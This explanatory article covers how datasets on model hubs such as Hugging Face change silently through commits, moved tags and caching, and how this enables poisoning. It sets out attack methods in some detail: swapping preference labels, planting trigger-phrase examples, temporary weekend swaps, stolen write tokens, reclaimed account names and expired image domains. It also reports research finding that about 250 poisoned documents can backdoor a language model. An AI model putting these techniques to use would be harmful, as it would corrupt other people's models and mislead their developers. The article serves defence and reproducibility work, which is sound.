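# Mutable dataset repositories, revision pinning and remote loading code on model hubs

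## What is a dataset repository, and what happens when a program loads one?

A model hub is a website where people publish machine-learning models and the data for training them, so that other people's programs can download both. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company reported that the Hub held more than 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, and anyone can load a public one into a program with a single line of Python. That line has to name the dataset but can leave out the version. The owner can change the contents at any time, so a line that leaves out the version can fetch different data next month.

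Most such changes are harmless or welcome, such as corrected labels or extra examples. But some could be data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A language model gets its general abilities from large amounts of text, but developers shape how it answers people with much smaller datasets, which are more exposed to poisoning. An instruction dataset holds example requests with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. A preference dataset holds pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, and training pushes the model towards the better kind. These datasets affect the model's behaviour fairly directly, so a small edit can change what it learns. For example, if a preference dataset has columns named "chosen" and "rejected", swapping the names reverses every comparison without changing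 any of the answers. A subtler attacker might add examples in which the assistant gives bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears. The number of examples needed depends on the model and the training method.

### What the repository contains

Each dataset on the Hub is normally stored in a repository, which is a folder with a recorded history. The repository's name has the form `org/name`, where `org` is the person or organisation that owns it. It contains the data files, usually in common formats such as CSV, JSON or Parquet, and a file called README.md, which the Hub displays on the dataset's page as the "dataset card", a description for human readers. The top of the README can also hold a block of settings in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, this block records details such as the licence and language, and it can also hold the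 dataset configuration, which determines the files that a program will load. Somebody who edits the README can therefore change what users get without touching a data file.

According to Hugging Face's *Downloading datasets*, anyone with write access to a repository can add a new version of it. In practice, that means the owner or, if an organisation owns the dataset, members whose roles allow it. The organisation's administrators set those roles.

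The Hub also offers Storage Buckets, which hold files without commits or any other history. The loading function described below accepts both repositories and buckets, but a user can't request an earlier version of the data in a bucket.

### Commits, branches and tags

A repository's history comes from Git, a program that software developers use to track versions. Git stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. According to Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*, the program first computes a checksum, a short string that depends on a file's contents, for every file. It then stores a listing of the folder that refers to the files by their checksums. Finally, it writes the commit, which points to that listing and holds the author's name, a message and a pointer to the previous commit, its parent.

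The commit has its own 40-character checksum, called the commit hash. Changing one character in a data file changes the file's checksum, which changes the folder listing, which changes the commit hash. The commit also includes its parent's hash, so its own hash depends on all the earlier history.

Git lets people refer to commits by name instead of typing a 40-character identifier. A branch is a pointer to a commit, and Git moves it forward each time somebody commits to that branch. On the Hub, the default branch is "main". A tag is a name for one particular commit, and publishers typically use tags to mark releases.

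Git's developers illustrate these names with three commits, whose hashes begin fdf4fc, cac0ca and 1a410e. Suppose that these are three versions of a dataset called `org/reviews`: a first upload of film reviews, a second version without the duplicates, and a third with some labels corrected. The branch "main" points to the third commit, and the owner has tagged the second "v1.0". The owner then adds 500 new reviews in a fourth commit, whose hash begins, say, 7b21e9.

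| Revision that a program requests | Commit it gets before the addition | Commit it gets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | 1a410e (third) | 7b21e9 (fourth) |
| `v1.0` | cac0ca (second) | cac0ca (second) |
| the full hash beginning 1a410e | 1a410e (third) | 1a410e (third) |

Only "main" has moved. The third commit remains in the repository as the parent of the fourth, and a program that has its hash can still request it.

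The tag stayed where it was because the owner didn't move it. Git lets an owner move a tag, although its developers write in that introduction that a tag "never moves", which is right for normal use. The command `git tag -f` replaces an existing tag with a new one of the same name. In its manual page, Git's developers call doing this after other people have seen the old tag "the insane thing", and describe it as a security issue because people have to be able to trust tag names.

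Git gives some protection here, because somebody who already has a copy of the repository keeps the old tag when they pull updates. By contrast, Hugging Face's download software updates its local record of a branch or tag name to the latest commit hash whenever a program downloads a file by that name, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. So a tag on the Hub is as mutable as a branch, though owners have less reason to move it.

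### From a name to a table of data

Python programs commonly load Hub datasets with `load_dataset`, a function in Hugging Face's `datasets` library. Suppose a program runs `load_dataset("org/reviews")` after the fourth commit.

The library first needs a revision, meaning the version to load. The call above omits the optional `revision` argument, and according to the reference entry in Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, "the default version 'main' corresponds to their 'main' branch". According to the same entry, a user can instead supply "a commit SHA or a git tag of the dataset repository", where SHA is another word for the hash. The example in Hugging Face's *Load* also allows branches, with a comment beside the argument that reads "tag name, or branch name, or commit hash". The user passes any of these as ordinary text in the same argument. The function accepts `revision="v1.0"` just as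 it accepts a full hash, and a user who writes it may well think they have fixed the version.

Next, the program has to find the commit that "main" points to. *Use huggingface_hub cache*, a change made in August 2024 by lhoestq (2024), one of the `datasets` library's developers, made the library download files through Hugging Face's general download client. By default, the client downloads the latest version on "main", according to Hugging Face's guide to it. In its cache on the user's disk, the client keeps a small text file for each branch or tag, containing the full hash of the commit that the name last pointed to. It also keeps a separate folder for each commit, named after the hash. In the example, the file for "main" now contains the hash beginning 7b21e9. If a user supplies a full 40-character hash, the client uses it without looking up a branch or tag. The user who supplied no revision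 still received one exact commit, and can identify it from the folder names in the cache.

Then the library works out which files to read and how. If the README has a configuration, the library follows it. For the film reviews it might look like this:

```yaml
configs:
- config_name: default
  data_files:
  - split: train
    path: "reviews/*.csv"
  - split: test
    path: "heldout.csv"
```

A split is a part of the data with a particular use, such as training or testing a model. A dataset can also have several configurations, also called subsets. Hugging Face's *Data files Configuration* gives the example of speech datasets with one configuration for each language. A program can choose a configuration by name, and the owner can mark one as the default for programs that don't. A configuration can also hold settings for the file reader, such as the character that separates columns in a CSV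 file.

If there is no configuration, the library goes by the names of files and folders. It puts `train.csv` in the training split and `test.csv` in the test split, and it recognises common variants such as "dev" for validation data. When no name fits a pattern, all the files become a single training split, as Hugging Face's *Structure your repository* sets out. (Datasets could once carry a Python loading script for this job, which the library downloaded and ran on the user's machine.)

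These rules give the owner several ways to change what a program receives. The asterisk in the example matches every CSV file in the `reviews` folder, so any CSV file the owner later adds there joins the training data with no change to the configuration. If the owner makes a different configuration the default, the result of a plain `load_dataset` call changes even if every data file stays the same.

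Once it has its list of files, the library downloads any that are not already on disk. The download client stores each file under a hash of its contents and links to it from the folder for the commit, so two commits that contain the same file share one copy. The library then uses a builder, a component specific to the file format, to turn the files into a table with typed columns. The builder saves the table in the Arrow format, which programs can read straight from disk. According to Hugging Face's *Cache management*, these tables go into a second cache, separate from the downloaded files. Later calls can reuse both caches, which complicates what a user sees after an edit. Finally, the function returns the splits that the program requested, or all of them if it specified none.

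Hugging Face's *Build and load* lists what the library checks during loading: the number of splits, the number of examples in each split, the list of downloaded files, and the files' SHA-256 checksums. Only the checksum test compares the contents of the files, and it is off by default. If somebody replaced `heldout.csv` with a file of the same name and the same number of rows, the other checks would presumably pass. When a check fails, the library raises an error. Hugging Face tells users that the likely cause is a change by the dataset's author, and suggests that they open a discussion on the dataset's page to get the expected values updated. This is a sensible way to catch incomplete downloads and honest mistakes, but it offers little defence against the owner, or someone with the owner's access, who could presumably update the expected values to match the new data.

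A program can also stream a dataset by setting `streaming=True`. The library then reads the data over the network as the program iterates over it, without downloading the files in advance or caching them. This suits datasets too large for the user's disk, but unless the program saves the data itself, the user has no local copy to compare with the repository afterwards.

### The Parquet export

The Hub also automatically makes a copy of many datasets in Parquet, a file format that stores a table column by column so that a program can read only the columns it needs. Hugging Face makes these copies mainly to power the table that visitors can browse and search on each dataset's page. People can also download the Parquet files or query them with tools such as DuckDB and Pandas.

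Hugging Face's documentation is slightly inconsistent about which datasets get a Parquet export. According to *Data Studio*, the Hub converts the first 5 GB of every dataset that is not already in Parquet, while *Overview* refers to public datasets under 5 GB. The two can be reconciled, since larger datasets get a partial export, in folders with names such as "partial-train". Private datasets get an export only if the owner has a paid plan.

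A bot with the account name parquet-converter puts the export on a separate branch, `refs/convert/parquet`, rather than on "main", and opens a discussion in the repository to tell the owner, as in *[bot] Conversion to Parquet*. If the dataset was already in Parquet, the branch mostly holds links to the original files. But if those files store their rows in very large blocks, the Hub writes new files, according to Hugging Face's *List Parquet files*.

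The export's branch, `refs/convert/parquet`, can come to point to different files, just as "main" can. Its commits have their own hashes, so a researcher who records only the hash of a commit on "main" has not recorded which version of the export they used.

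## How can a published dataset change without its users noticing?

Git records most edits to a dataset on the Hub, and anyone can read the record on the dataset's page. Users miss the edits because they rarely have a reason to revisit that page, and the programs they run don't display the history. An owner who openly corrects a mistake can therefore change other people's training data without anybody noticing.

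### How the contents behind a name change

The simplest case is a new commit on "main". The history shows who made it and when, their message, and which files changed. A typical example is *the-stack-metadata* (2023), a companion repository with information about the code in The Stack, BigCode's very large collection of source code. BigCode is an open research collaboration on language models that write code. The history of one folder in the repository lists two commits: "added data" on 12 January 2023 and "removed opt out repos for the stack v1.2" on 13 March. Somebody who first loaded the folder in April would have received different rows from somebody who loaded it in February, but neither of their programs would have shown these messages.

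Dataset owners can write commit messages that are vague or explain nothing. For a large Parquet file, the commit history shows that the file changed but not which rows did.

People without write access can propose an edit as a pull request, which the owner can then merge, or accept into the branch. This leaves a fuller record than a direct commit, since each pull request has its own page showing the proposal and any discussion. But users who don't follow the discussion hear no more about a merge than about a direct commit. The titles may not help much either. The Stack's list of discussions and pull requests on Hugging Face includes entries called "Update README.md" and "Fix typo". These were probably harmless, but an edit called "Update README.md" could also change the dataset configuration, and with it the files that everyone loads, without the history listing any change to the data.

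Moving a tag leaves less of a trace. Commits don't contain tags, so the commit history doesn't show that "v1.0" used to point somewhere else. Users can most easily detect the change by comparing the tag's current commit hash with one they wrote down earlier or still have in their cache.

Branches move often, and even attentive users can lose track of them. In May 2023 amezasor, who had read the table of versions on The Stack's dataset page, still couldn't tell which branch held which version. In *Unclear mapping of dataset versions to project branches*, amezasor asked whether version 1.2 was on "main" or on a branch called "v1.2.a1". Someone from BigCode replied that it was on "main", because the team had already merged the other branch into it. Until the merge, "main" had presumably held version 1.1.

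Changes to files outside the repository are harder to detect. Some datasets hold links instead of the data itself, such as the web addresses of images with their captions. If the owner of one of those websites replaces an image, the repository's history and commit hash stay the same, and the dataset's owner may not know about the change. Datasets with loading scripts could have the same problem, because a script could download its data from any website. Even after lhoestq's change to the download code, the library kept its own cache for files that scripts fetched from elsewhere. The optional checksum test could catch a replaced file if the dataset's metadata included the old checksum, but few users are likely to turn it on.

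In the description of Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), the company recommends Storage Buckets, which keep no history, for "mutable, large-scale raw data".

Sometimes the dataset stays the same but the software around it changes. In *Long-term reproducibility for `load_dataset`?*, a user describes a program that loaded a collection of spam text messages. It ran in a Docker image, a frozen copy of all the software that a program needs. About ten months later, the same program in the same image stopped with an error. According to a reply, the old version of Hugging Face's download client was incompatible with recent changes on the Hub. Even with the image frozen, the program still depended on a website that other people were changing. The error alerted the user to the problem, but if the program had returned slightly different data instead, they would probably have carried on.

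### The same line of code on Monday and on Friday

Suppose a researcher runs `load_dataset("org/reviews")` on Monday, when "main" points to the commit whose hash begins 7b21e9. On Wednesday the owner merges a pull request that corrects 200 labels and deletes 50 reviews, creating a new commit whose hash begins c58d03. When the researcher runs the same line again on Friday, the result depends on the version of the `datasets` library, the cache and the internet connection.

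| How the program runs on Friday | Data it receives |
|---|---|
| On a machine that has never loaded the dataset | Friday's |
| With version 2.15.0, and Monday's copy in the cache | Probably Monday's |
| With version 2.16.0 or later, online | Friday's |
| With version 2.16.0 or later, offline, and only Monday's copy in the cache | Monday's |
| Streaming, online | Friday's |

Version 2.16.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, released on 22 December 2023, fixed a fault that made `load_dataset` reuse cached data "even if the dataset was updated on Hugging Face", according to NewReleases' *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, which reproduces the developers' notes. In a small test that showed the fault in version 2.15.0, a user uploaded a dataset containing the numbers 1, 2 and 3, loaded it, replaced the numbers with 2, 3 and 4, and loaded it again. The library still returned 1, 2 and 3, and returned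 the new numbers only when the user forced it to download everything again.

This fault accidentally pinned the data. A researcher who kept the same machine and cache would keep training on the same data whatever the owner did, but a colleague with a new computer would get Friday's data from the same code. The fault also stopped users from getting corrections. In *How exactly does datasets versioning work?*, a dataset owner describes finding duplicates in their data, uploading corrected files and raising the version number in the loading script. The library's test command still used the old files from the cache, and the owner asked how to make users' programs download the new version automatically.

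The old behaviour didn't protect everyone either. In *Load_dataset split='test' not working*, gpric024 had been loading the French-English test split of wmt14, a translation dataset, for months. One day the same line began generating the training split instead, as if the library were ignoring the `split` argument. The user had seen that the repository had changed a couple of days before. The maintainer who made the latest changes thought they were minor and couldn't reproduce the problem. They guessed that the user had been working from a cached copy until then, and that a very old version of the library was now trying and failing to rebuild it from the updated repository. If so, the cache had accidentally pinned the dataset for months, until a small edit to the repository triggered the rebuild.

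Version 2.16.0 fixed this by including the commit hash in the name of the folder where the library caches its finished tables. On Friday, the library resolves "main" to c58d03, finds no folder for that commit and builds the tables again. It reuses a copy only if it belongs to the right commit, although Hugging Face still describes reusing an existing dataset as the default, which could easily suggest that Friday's run would get Monday's data. At first, version 2.16.0 could still reload copies that version 2.15.0 had cached, so upgrading may not have ended the old behaviour immediately for every user.

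In the same release, the library also began downloading the Parquet export for many datasets with loading scripts instead of running the script. The export and the script's output should contain the same rows, but someone who upgraded the library could get a different copy of the data even if the dataset's owner had edited nothing.

After Wednesday's edit, the researcher will usually see progress bars as the library downloads the changed files and rebuilds the tables. But any commit gives a new hash, even one that only fixes a typo in the README, and the library presumably rebuilds the tables then too, although it can reuse the downloaded files. So the researcher can learn at most from the progress bars that something in the repository has changed, and the bars look much the same on a first run.

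### Working offline

Since version 2.16.0, the library has been able to load a cached dataset when it can't reach the Hub. This is useful on university computing clusters, where the training machines often have no internet connection. The library loads the most recently modified copy in the cache and prints a message saying so. A researcher who runs everything offline will therefore keep using the same data until somebody updates the cache.

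In this fallback, the library ignored the `revision` argument, so it could load the wrong version when the cache held more than one. Suppose the researcher has loaded both Monday's and Friday's data to compare them, and then asks for Monday's commit by its full hash while offline. They could receive Friday's data instead. A message would mention a cached copy, but it is easy to overlook in the output of a long training run.

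The developers have fixed part of this. According to NewReleases, version 4.5.0, from January 2026, raises an error early if the user asks for an invalid revision. Before that, a mistyped revision could also load whatever copy was in the cache. The change didn't fix the case where the revision is valid but the Hub can't be reached. In late April 2026, a proposed fix for that case was still waiting for the developers' approval.

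### Telling users about an edit

The software doesn't notify users of edits, so they depend on the publisher to announce them. Some publishers plan for this from the start. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of problems with difficulty labels for testing language models, expected about two updates a year and said they would be announced on Hugging Face, with the commits of older versions listed in the README. Users still have to read the page to learn of an update, but the list lets them go back to the version they used before.

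Publishers of ordinary public datasets can't do much more to reach their users, because people can load these datasets without giving their names. Users of a gated dataset have to log in and accept conditions before they can download the files, and the publisher can require their contact details. BigCode did this for The Stack, and it had an unusually strong reason to reach its users.

### The Stack and the right to withdraw

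BigCode built The Stack from public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. BigCode says it introduced the dataset on 27 October 2022 and opened a process for withdrawing code on 15 November. According to The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, a developer checks on a website whether their code is in the dataset, chooses which repositories to withdraw, and files a public request through a ready-made link. BigCode then leaves that code out of the next version.

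The changelog in the *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives the sizes of the dataset after the removal of near-duplicate files:

| Version | What BigCode took out | Other changes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (October 2022) | – | First release, with 30 programming languages and 18 licences | 1.5 TB |
| 1.1 (December 2022) | Code under three licences (MPL, EPL and LGPL), and withdrawals up to 15 November 2022 | 358 languages and 193 licences | 3 TB |
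| 1.2 (2023) | Withdrawals up to 9 February 2023 | Stricter removal of near-duplicates | 2.7 TB |

(The changelog dates the last set of withdrawals to February 2022, which must be a slip, because the dataset didn't exist yet.)

BigCode dropped the three licences because they are "weak copyleft", meaning that people who change the code and pass it on generally have to share their changes under the same licence. BigCode had meant to include only code with fewer conditions. Version 1.1 therefore fixed a legal problem and also removed the code of people who had asked for its removal.

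Removing code from the newest version of a dataset doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. Under BigCode's terms of use for The Stack, anyone who requests access agrees to update their own copy to "the most recent usable version" that the maintainers specify, and BigCode promises to email users when that version changes. Anyone who shares the dataset has to pass on the same terms. According to The Turing Way, people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, so there may have been many copies to update.

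These terms are in tension with the usual advice on reproducibility. Hugging Face asks users of its library to pin the revision of the datasets they load so that they can repeat their experiments. A user who pinned version 1.0 of The Stack and never updated would keep all the code that people had since withdrawn. Users can meet both requests by pinning a version for each experiment and moving to a newer one when BigCode tells them to. But that takes some effort, and BigCode presumably can't check what people keep on their own disks.

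The update also brings in every other change to the dataset. Somebody who moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 to respect the withdrawals also got about twelve times as many programming languages and twice as much data, so they couldn't fairly compare models trained on the two versions. A smaller release that only removed the withdrawn code would have made it easier to comply. BigCode may have since moved toward such releases. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on a 2026 update of The Stack, withdrawn code now disappears in "subsequent patch releases".

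The speed of updates also mattered to people who withdrew their code. BigCode's *The Stack* describes a plan to update the dataset every three months, depending on the number of requests. Version 1.1 excluded code withdrawn up to and including the day the formal process opened. A developer who asked one day later had to wait for version 1.2. BigCode removed withdrawn repositories from the companion metadata in a commit on 13 March 2023, almost four months after such a request. BigCode planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if it could no longer maintain it.

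Announcements of new versions seem to have been patchy. The Stack's terms refer users to a discussion on the dataset's page for the latest usable version. lvwerra opened that discussion, *Latest version of The Stack*, to keep the community informed. It appears to contain no later message from BigCode that names a version, only a long post by someone who had made their own expanded dataset, so users who followed the link would not have learned which version was the latest. They may well have received emails instead, and they could have checked the changelog.

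It's harder to decide what should happen to models trained on code that its authors have since withdrawn. kiyono, in *Queries for the latest usable version*, asked whether developers would have to retrain their models from scratch each time a new version came out. The terms cover copies of the dataset but don't mention models. Retraining a large model every three months would be very expensive, so few developers would probably agree to it. In practice, withdrawing code mostly keeps it out of future training runs.

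Even with these limits, those programmers were better off than if The Stack could not have been edited. A dataset that can't be edited keeps its private information, its licensing mistakes and the work of people who want to opt out. But an attacker with the access an owner uses to remove such things could add something else.

### How often do repositories change?

No one appears to have studied how often dataset repositories on the Hub change after release. Researchers have studied model repositories, which use the same version system, but people edit models for different reasons, so their figures are only a rough guide to datasets.

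*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was only 27 minutes, presumably because people upload a model in several steps and tidy up the description as they go. Some very long gaps raised the mean to 52.6 days. An edit after a long gap matters more because people have had time to start relying on the repository.

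Some commit counts are misleading. One repository had 97,237 commits, and the researchers attribute such numbers mostly to programs that commit automatically, for instance after every training step. The averages also weight every repository equally, whether it has no users or thousands, so a few busy repositories with many users could expose far more people to changes than one would guess from the 71% figure.

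Tagged releases would make changes easier to follow, but they may be uncommon. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) drew on a collection of 380,000 models and classified more than 200,000 commits to models on the Hub. It also collected more than 1,200 tagged releases, but these came from only 127 models. Unless the study left out many other models with tags, very few publishers gave their users a named version to request.

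Corrections can also fail to reach the Hub. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared 904 models on the Hub with their developers' GitHub code repositories. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on the Hub. In 39.4% of the model families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and came after long delays. The researchers compared commit times rather than tracing each correction from one site to the other, so the true delays could be longer. Many datasets also have a GitHub page, and a user who reads there that the publisher has corrected the labels may load the dataset from the Hub the same day and still get the old labels.

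## How could an attacker swap the data after a dataset has gained users?

In a data swap, an attacker replaces a dataset's contents after people have begun to use it. The dataset is clean at first, and people inspect it, train models on it, recommend it and copy its name into their code. The attacker then changes the files behind that name, and programs that load "main" receive the new files the next time they run. Because the dataset already has users, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try a suspicious new one.

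If an attacker rewrites a few hundred answers but keeps the file names, columns and number of rows, the training program will run as before, and the library's default checks will probably pass. Datasets with loading scripts offered a faster attack, since an attacker could replace the script to run code on the user's machine.

### Reviews, citations and download counts

A researcher might read 500 rows of `org/reviews` in March and find nothing wrong, but that check covers only the commit they read. If somebody replaces the files in June, a new user can't rely on the check for the data they will download. Citations have the same weakness. A paper that names a dataset without a commit hash is evidence, at most, that the copy its authors used was sound, and readers can't tell which copy that was.

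Download counts are even worse evidence. The Hub shows one count for the whole repository, so after a swap, the number beside the new files still includes downloads of the old ones. People can also fake download counts. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a malicious model repository that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers are suspected of inflating both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy.

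An organisation with years of honest releases is unlikely to poison its own data. Its reputation doesn't protect users if an attacker takes over its account, though, and a popular dataset is a more attractive target.

### A swap that lasts a weekend

An attacker who wants to avoid notice may do best to restore the original files afterwards. If they change `org/reviews` on Friday evening and restore it on Sunday night, anyone who views or loads the dataset on Monday gets the right data. The history of "main" should contain two extra commits, but a user would have to open the history and find the commit messages odd enough to investigate. If the attacker instead moved a tag to altered data for the weekend and then moved it back, "main" wouldn't contain those two commits. Git also allows people to rewrite a branch's history, so an attacker with enough access might be able to remove the extra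 commits from view.

The people who loaded the dataset over the weekend still have the altered files in their caches, and restoring the repository does not change the models they trained. Some of them may also have published their own datasets that include the altered rows.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack on Wikipedia snapshots, called frontrunning. Many language datasets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, and Wikipedia starts a new one of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software copies articles in order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before then enters the snapshot and stays there even if a moderator reverts it on the live site an hour later.

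About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real share lower.

Somebody with write access to a dataset on the Hub wouldn't need to time a swap as carefully as a malicious Wikipedia edit. Many volunteers check recent Wikipedia edits, but probably nobody checks changes to most datasets, so a swap could easily last for days. Timing could still help an attacker with a particular target. If they knew that a company rebuilt its training data every Saturday night, they could keep the swap to a few hours.

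### Who could make the change?

| Person | What they need | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Nothing more | A commit from the usual account |
| Someone with a stolen access token | A token that allows writing | Probably also a commit from the usual account |
| An outside contributor | The owner's approval of a pull request | A page with the proposal and any discussion |
| Someone who registers an abandoned account name | A name that the Hub has made available again | A new repository with a short history |

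The swap is easiest for the dataset's owner, who could publish something useful, wait until it's popular and then change it. This takes patience, and if anyone finds out, the commits point to the owner's account. Other people can also gain write access later, for example when an organisation adds members or a volunteer hands over a project.

An attacker could use a stolen access token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. People often paste tokens into their code while testing it, and sometimes they publish the code without removing them. In November 2023, researchers at the company Lasso Security searched GitHub and the Hub for text in the format of a Hugging Face token, then checked with the Hub whether each token still worked and what it allowed (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*).

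Lasso's researchers found 1,681 valid tokens for the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. The tokens of 655 users had write access, 77 of them to organisations' repositories. The researchers could write to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. They created a new model repository in Meta's Llama organisation to show that the access was real, but Lanyado doesn't mention any change to a dataset. Lasso told the owners, and many of them revoked their tokens the same day.

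Hugging Face has since made stolen tokens harder to use. After a security breach in 2024, the company said it had removed organisation tokens and expanded its system for finding and invalidating leaked tokens, according to SecurityWeek. It now scans every upload for passwords and tokens, and emails the user if it finds one that works. Anyone who finds another person's token can invalidate it by sending it to the Hub, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains. Users can create "fine-grained" tokens that work only for particular repositories, and automated publishing systems can use short-lived tokens.

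In 2024 Hugging Face planned to retire its older, broader tokens "in the near future", but its documentation still offers a "write" token, which can change every repository that its user can change. Organisations on paid plans can refuse these tokens or require an administrator to approve new ones. The default setting accepts them, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*.

Leaks have also continued. Tenable's *LLaVA-NeXT HuggingFace Token Disclosure* (2025) describes a token with high privileges in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, a project on models that handle images and text. The token exposed three organisations on the Hub. Tenable, a security company, contacted the project repeatedly from 14 April to 2 June 2025 and published its warning on 10 June, when there was still no fix. Under the current rules, Tenable could have invalidated the token itself.

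An attacker could also steal credentials from the hub. In July 2026 an intruder took some of the credentials used by Hugging Face's own services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public datasets, but it advises users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

An outside contributor has to persuade the owner to merge a change, which may not be very hard. Suppose someone offers to remove the duplicates from a dataset and sends a new Parquet file. The history won't show which rows changed, so the owner would have to compare the two tables. If the contributor has removed 3,000 real duplicates and also altered 200 answers, a busy owner could easily check only the duplicates and merge the file.

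Owners may be even less careful with requests from a familiar bot. One bot on the Hub offers to convert models to Safetensors, a safer file format. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers used a malicious model to impersonate this bot. An attacker could have done the same to send pull requests to any model whose owner trusted the bot. The researchers demonstrated this only with models, but dataset owners also get routine messages from bots.

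**Abandoned names.** After an owner deletes an account, the Hub lets someone else register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. In the simpler one, the owner has deleted the repositories along with the account, so programs that load them fail with an error until an attacker registers the name and uploads something at the old address.

The other way, which is harder to notice, is to take over a dataset's old address. Suppose DentalAI transfers its repositories to a company that has bought it, then deletes its old account. The Hub redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update the address in their code. If an attacker then registers "DentalAI" and creates a repository with the old name, the redirect stops and those programs start downloading the attacker's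 files.

The researchers tried this on a model that Google's Vertex AI service still offered after its author had deleted their account. They registered the deleted account's name, uploaded their own model and gained access to the machine that ran it for Google's service. Google now checks every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

Saraf and Balassiano worked with models, but datasets have the same kind of address. Legit Security had earlier found that the old name of a renamed account also became available, and it searched web archives for models and datasets that might be affected. The Information reported Hugging Face's reply that it automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets after a renaming. That probably protects the most valuable targets, but less popular datasets can still have hundreds of users. Users who had pinned a commit would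 presumably get an error, because the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that commit.

### Split-view poisoning

The closest academic result comes from the other half of the work by Carlini and colleagues, which covers ten datasets that contain links to images instead of the images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption.

A website's owner can replace an image without editing the list, and websites change owners. People rent domain names for a limited period, and anyone can buy a name that isn't renewed. The buyer then decides which images later users of the dataset download from that domain. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the dataset and those who download it later see different images at the same address.

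For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. An attacker wouldn't have to wait for a dataset to age. On the day COYO-700M, another image dataset, was released, about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Some of the domains had expired during the nearly a year it took to collect the dataset.

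To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains for each and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only "not found" errors.

They also tested whether such small shares could matter. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a filter for sexual content flag a harmless image, and this worked more than 90% of the time.

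In the proposed defence, the maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of every image, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them.

The main drawback of checking hashes is that websites often change images for ordinary reasons, such as resizing them. The researchers had an original copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset, with 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who applied the check would have lost 1.8 million available images, most of which were probably harmless. A looser test that allows small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to pass it.

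Even an exact hash check works only if people run it. Two older face datasets had included hashes before the study, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

Someone with write access to a dataset repository on the Hub can edit the images, captions and published hashes together, whereas the buyer of an expired domain can replace only the images. Users therefore need a checksum that the attacker can't change, such as a commit hash in their own code. Files stored in the repository don't change when a website redesigns its pages, so an exact check rejects far fewer harmless files than it did for Conceptual Captions.

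### How few rows could matter?

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) from scratch, and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

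About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every size of model, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With only 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model.

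If this holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need to replace much of a large dataset, and users can't rely on the clean rows to offset the bad ones. A swap would also be harder to spot in a larger dataset, because 250 rows are a smaller share of it.

But the study doesn't show that changing 250 rows of any dataset will give an attacker what they want. It didn't test models with more than 13 billion parameters, and in the training from scratch, the main goal was to make models produce gibberish, which is probably easier to teach than, say, writing code with a hidden weakness. The study also left open whether the effect would survive all the later training that companies give their models before release. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they tested neither a data swap nor the filters that might remove strange text. Those documents averaged around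 1,700 tokens (pieces of words), much longer than many rows in an instruction dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose an instruction dataset has 50,000 rows and about 1,000 downloads a day (30,000 a month), and 5% of downloads are pinned to an exact earlier commit. The real share is probably lower, since Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, rated only 2 of 1,668 public code repositories as safe in this respect. An attacker with a stolen token rewrites 250 rows (0.5% of the dataset) and restores the originals two days later.

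The number of downloads that contain the altered rows is then

1,000 downloads a day × 2 days × 0.95 = 1,900.

The result depends heavily on how long the swap lasts and how many users pin:

| Share of downloads that are pinned | Swap lasts 2 days | Swap lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 28,500 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 95% | 100 | 1,500 |

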